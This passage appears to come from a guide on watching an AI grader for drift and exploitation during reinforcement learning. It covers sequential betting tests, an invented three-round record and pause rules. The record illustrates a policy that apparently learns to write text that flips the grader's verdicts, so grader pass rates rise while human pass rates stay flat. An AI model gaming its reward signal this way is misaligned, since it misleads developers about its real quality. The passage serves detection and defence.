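In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that continuous monitoring with a standard test, repeated after every new score, gave false alarms in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a test that works like a series of fair bets against the claim that the grader is unchanged. If the grader is unchanged, the chance that the bettor ever multiplies the initial stake by 20 is at most 5%, however often the result is checked.

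The reference set also has to be large enough, and the checks frequent enough, for the test to detect a change in the grader. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the test detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 reference outputs and one check for every five new outputs. With 50 reference outputs and one check for every twenty new outputs, it detected the change in only four runs.

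The following invented record covers three rounds, with 126 new outputs checked in each.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the reference set | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Blind verdicts that were right | 104 | 103 | 101 |
| Corrections | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Backfires | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| Final verdicts that were right | 106 | 102 | 91 |
| Outputs passed by the grader | 48% | 55% | 66% |
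| Outputs passed by people | 46% | 47% | 46% |

The grader's scores on the reference set are steady, so the grader has not changed. But it passes more and more outputs that people judge no better than before, and it increasingly changes correct verdicts to wrong ones. If corrections and backfires were equally likely, a split as uneven as 5 corrections to 15 backfires would occur only about 4% of the time. The policy has probably learned to write something that makes the grader change its verdict.

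The developer should set the rules for pausing before training starts, when there is no promising run to protect.

| Pause when | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scores shift by more than the agreed limit | The model, prompt or rubric changed | Find the change, then recalibrate, rescore or withhold the grader |
| Backfires clearly outnumber corrections | History or persuasive text is overturning sound verdicts | Use the blind verdicts and read the outputs behind the backfires |
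| The grader's pass rate rises but the human pass rate doesn't | The policy is exploiting the grader | Add the exploit to the test outputs and change the grader |
| Most groups tie | The rubric is too easy, or the grader has stopped telling outputs apart | Score the reference set, then revise the rubric or withhold the grader |

A complete record makes the cause much easier to find. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends saving the rubric, prompts, thresholds and normalisation method with each version of the grader, since all of them affect the reward. The developer should also save the policy at every round. Fixing the grader doesn't undo what the policy has learned from it, so training should resume from the last policy saved before the problem began.
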